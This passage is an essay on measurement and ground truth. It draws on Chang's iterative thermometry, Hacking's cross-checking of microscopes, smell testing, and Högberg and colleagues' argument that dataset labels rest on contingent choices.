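Suppose an ideal engine runs between boiling water and melting ice, and takes in 1.366 units of heat for every unit it gives off. If the two temperatures are 100 degrees apart, ice must melt at 100 / 0.366, or about 273 degrees, and water must boil at about 373.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule linked the absolute scale to real thermometers by measuring how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, they established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the absolute scale for practical purposes. This agreement is better support than consistency among the air thermometers alone, because the absolute scale could have disagreed with all of them. But the check was not fully independent, because their gas experiments required existing thermometers.

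Chang calls this gradual improvement "epistemic iteration". People accept an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. The NYU notes give an example from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two liquids. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless the vessel starts at the mixture's temperature, which the experimenter doesn't yet know. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel at a rough estimate of that temperature, measure the mixture, and repeat with the vessel set to the new reading.

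Suppose the liquids would settle at 60°C without the vessel, but the vessel's starting temperature contributes a fifth of the result:

mixture = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × vessel

| Round | Vessel at the start | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50°C | 58°C |
| 2 | 58°C | 59.6°C |
| 3 | 59.6°C | 59.92°C |

Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error, even though the experimenter never knows the right answer. A bad first guess does little harm. If the vessel starts at 0°C, the fourth round gives almost the same result as the third does in this example.

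However, this works only for errors that the procedure makes smaller. If the thermometer always reads one degree too high, the readings will settle at 61°C, and more rounds won't help. Chang argues that scientists cannot judge progress by truth, because they cannot compare their results with it directly, and that they should look for improvements in qualities such as precision, consistency and scope. He compares iteration to looking through his scratched glasses and seeing the scratches on them, but he doesn't claim that it guarantees truth. A thermometer with a constant error can become more precise and consistent without becoming more accurate, so the experimenter also needs a thermometer that works differently.

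Scientists gave a lot of weight to agreement between methods when they measured very high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, including timing how long hot objects took to cool. In a passage quoted in the NYU notes, Chang says that each of the critics' standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

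### When different microscopes agree

Such agreement is good evidence only if the methods are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking discusses a case in which a shared error seems very unlikely.

Under a low-power electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dots called dense bodies. These might be real parts of the platelet or artefacts created by the instrument or the preparation. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts. Researchers placed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that they could find the same part of the same cell again. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope, then applied a fluorescent stain to some and photographed those with a light microscope. The dots appeared in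 exactly the same arrangement under both microscopes, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes.

An electron microscope's image depends on how electrons pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope's image depends on how stained material gives off light. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if these unrelated processes kept producing identical false patterns. Suppose a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear and each microscope creates five false dots at random. There are about 75 million ways to choose five places out of 100, so the two patterns would match by chance about once in 75 million slices.

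This calculation applies only if the causes of the false dots are unrelated. If the chemicals that preserve the slice make it form lumps, both microscopes will show the lumps because they are in the slice, even though they weren't in the living cell. Agreement between the microscopes also doesn't identify what the dots are. Hacking notes that microscopy alone cannot do this, and that biochemists have to investigate it.

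Older microscopes show why agreement between different types of instrument is better evidence than agreement within a type. Into the 1860s, scientists debated whether certain globules in living tissue were real. The globules were artefacts of the microscopes. Many microscopes had similar lens faults, so two of them could show the same globule even though it didn't exist. A test like Regnault's might have favoured such microscopes over better but less consistent ones.

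People can also trust an instrument without knowing exactly how it works. Hacking describes a microscope that produced images of molecules. Scientists first explained the images as something like shadows and later decided that they came from diffraction, the bending of waves around an object, but they accepted the images as accurate throughout. Practical tests matter more than knowing how the instrument works. For example, a biologist can push a glass needle into part of a cell and watch through the microscope as fluid comes out there.

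### Checking an instrument on an object of known make

The metal grid provides another test of a microscope. Its makers draw a large grid in ink, write a letter in each square, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible, but the microscope shows the same lines and letters as the drawing. Hacking says he knows the image is right because people made the grid that way.

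One objection is that the shrinking process might distort the grid, and the obvious way to check is with a microscope, the very instrument being tested. Hacking replies that about a dozen kinds of microscope, which work on different principles, all show the same grid. For them all to be wrong, the manufacturing process would have to create some other shape that each microscope happened to turn back into the original letters.

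The grid shows that a microscope reproduces small, hard metal shapes correctly, but the microscope may still be inaccurate on a soft, transparent cell, which may need stains that damage it. Similarly, essays that researchers generate themselves can show that a detector works on those essays, but the detector may still be inaccurate on others.

Hacking is partly answering Bas van Fraassen, who distinguishes things people can perceive without instruments from things they can't. As Larraín (2024) explains, van Fraassen allows belief in the first kind and lets people stay agnostic about the second, so he holds that a microscope shows us only images. Hacking concedes that someone could accept his account of seeing with a microscope and still keep van Fraassen's main philosophical positions. He also says that agreement among instruments is excellent but "not conclusive" evidence. For example, people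 looking at dark patches on a hot road from several angles may wrongly decide that they are puddles.

### When the property may not be one thing

Temperature was a fortunate case because one number describes it well. In *Sensory Measurements*, Barwich and Chang (2015) argue that scientists can also use iteration to measure human abilities, and discuss tests of people's sense of smell. In one common American test, people scratch and sniff 40 substances and get a single score. A test popular in central Europe separately measures how faint a smell people can notice, whether they can tell smells apart and whether they can name them.

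In one study, the choice between these smell tests affected the findings. Regnault's reasoning implies that at least one of them is faulty, but two good tests can also disagree because they measure different abilities. "The ability to smell" may be several abilities, since some people who had part of the brain removed became worse at identifying smells but not at noticing faint ones.

Another kind of test can help to separate them. If someone reports smelling nothing but sniffs differently when a bad smell is present, the nose is evidently detecting something, so the problem is probably not in the nose. Barwich and Chang quote the philosopher Eran Tal, who doubts that iteration will work as well for questionnaires about well-being as it did for physical quantities. The same doubt applies to labels for emotions or for a language model's beliefs, where it is unclear whether there is one correct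 value for the tests to agree on.

### Does a label become untrue because people made choices?

People chose steam as a fixed point for thermometers, assigned it the number 100 and chose air as the substance to measure with. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth involves choices like these. Even when a sensor records the data, someone has to decide which sensor to use, where to put it, when to take measurements and which labels to allow. They conclude that making a ground truth is "contingent, and therefore subjective".

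In their Mars example, accuracy rose from 74% to 92% when the developers merged 14 terrain types into 5 and trained a second program. The second program may not have been better at recognising terrain. If the first got 74 of 100 patches right, and 18 of its 26 mistakes confused types that the shorter list combines, translating its answers into the shorter list would raise its accuracy to 92% without changing the program.

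Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either list the right one without knowing its purpose. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which distinctions matter for a safe landing. But both lists can be true even if one calls a patch "rippled sand" and the other calls it "sand", just as water's boiling point can be given as either 100°C or 212°F.

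Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that ground truths are simply the best representations of natural facts, and reply that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. They are right, but this shows only that people could have asked a different question. Once people have settled on a question, the answer may not depend on them, just as where the mercury stopped did not depend on Cavendish once he had chosen to measure steam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes realists, who think measurement estimates properties that exist independently of the mind, and conventionalists, who think measurement operations help to define the quantity. It adds that these views are in principle consistent.

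A second objection is based on the view that experts are always right, or that they are neutral sensors. Högberg and colleagues answer that experts disagree with one another and even with their own earlier judgments. This is a good reason to doubt some expert labels, since it shows that experts make mistakes, but the decision to consult experts is not itself a reason for doubt.

Others suggest that more data would solve the problem, but Högberg and colleagues reply that no amount of data can remove the need for choices. More photographs of Mars can't determine whether a list should have 5 types or 14, but they can correct particular labels. For instance, an earlier photograph showing no crater at a location could prove that a crater now there, labelled "not fresh", is new.

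The last objection is that documenting all these choices takes too much work, and they answer that people need the documentation to use ground truths properly. The mushroom data support this answer. The compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, which was sensible for someone deciding what to eat. These labels are true if "poisonous" means "not known to be safe", but some may be false if it means "contains a poison". A developer who uses the second meaning and doesn't know about the compiler's choice could train a detector on false labels.

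Högberg and colleagues use the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context. They recommend making several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. They cite researchers who collected new ImageNet photographs and found that changing only how they selected photographs from the same source could greatly alter a program's accuracy. This didn't make the original labels false, but it showed that the original accuracy applied to a narrower range of photographs than people had assumed.

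This is similar to Regnault's method, but disagreement can mean something different. When his mercury thermometers gave two readings for the same temperature, at least one had to be wrong. When two sets of labels disagree, the labellers may have made mistakes or defined the property differently. Relabelling some of the examples under a single written definition would help to distinguish these cases, because only the disagreements caused by mistakes should remain.
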